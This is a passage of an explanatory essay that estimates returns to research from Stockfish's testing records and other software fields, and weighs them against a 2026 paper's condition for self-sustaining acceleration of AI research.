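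Counting tests also measures how many experiments can be run rather than how many ideas there are to test. If an AI programmer suggested ten times as many changes to Stockfish, the volunteers' computers could still test only as many as before. AI companies could face a similar limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. Epoch AI warns that its simple model will exaggerate the case for an explosion unless better software makes those experiments need much less computing power.

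### Other fields

The survey also estimated r for four other kinds of software. These include SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true, and software for linear programming, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints. They also include reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and efficiency means needing fewer trials.

| Field | Middle estimate of r | 90 percent range |
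|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but they are based on very little data. For each field, Erdil and colleagues combined a single average rate of progress over several years with a count of people publishing papers on the subject. The rate for SAT solvers is based on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and one sentence in another paper's abstract, which credits algorithms with at least as much progress as hardware. So although the SAT range is the only one entirely above 1, it may be the least reliable of the five.

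For the American economy, the survey puts r at only about 0.25. Research effort and productivity rose almost in step from 1948 to 2014, so it is very hard to tell how much the effort contributed. The survey could not rule out that this measure of effort had no effect on productivity. Testing on Fishtest rose and fell more independently of Stockfish's progress, so the chess data could separate λ from β.

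Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the other software estimates because its data are the best. That is statistically sensible, but computer vision is probably more similar to AI research, since it relies on neural networks, as most modern AI does. Anyone using these estimates therefore has to trade data quality against similarity to AI research. Even the vision estimate isn't an exact match, because it measures the compute needed to train a system, while the model of automated research depends on the compute needed to run one.

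### How strong is the loop now?

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so researchers have started trying to measure the loop directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in its version of September 2026, derives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration with three factors:

returns to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

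The returns to research are the same r as in chess. The middle factor was zero in chess because a stronger engine added nothing to the research effort, so the strength of the whole loop was zero regardless of r.

For AI, the paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to that score. The paper sets r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Under those assumptions, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

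The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. However, the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and according to the paper the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

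The value of 1 for r is also open to question. It comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the same shortcut that overstated r about threefold for Stockfish. On the other hand, one estimate that the paper lists has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows the strength of the loop under different values of r, with the gain of 9 percent per point unchanged:

| Assumption about r | r | Strength of the loop |
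|---|---|---|
| The shortcut overstates r as much as it did for Stockfish | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| AI research has the same r as Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| The paper's own assumption | 1 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 1.18 |

Only the last row exceeds the threshold of 1. If AI had made researchers twice as productive instead of four times, its value would fall to 0.59.

An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 percent, which is above the paper's threshold. The paper says that the effect has been growing. It reports that Anthropic compared AI systems with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. By the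 Elo formula, that is a lead of 100 points. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses AI, which may not match how much AI helps.

In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including data and computing power, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They would not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

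*Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay that predicts AI progress will look closer to linear than exponential, puts more weight on friction. It argues that adding AI agents and computing power to a problem brings more repetition and waste, which means a low λ in Jones's formula. Stockfish has a low λ, since ten times as much testing would make it improve only about 2.5 times as fast. Its r is still close to 1 because improvements also became harder to find only slowly. Waste alone is therefore not enough to stop a loop, which also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

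An r below 1 for software wouldn't rule out an explosion either, because better AI could also speed up chip design and earn money for more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that help one another. In a simple simulation, AI took over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields, and growth became infinite within six years. The chess record has no data on this kind of loop, because chip companies made faster processors for other customers and sales of chess programs didn't fund chip factories.

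Better estimates for AI would need records like those Stockfish's developers routinely publish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks AI companies to disclose how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It found no public data on how much the companies spend running AI systems for research.
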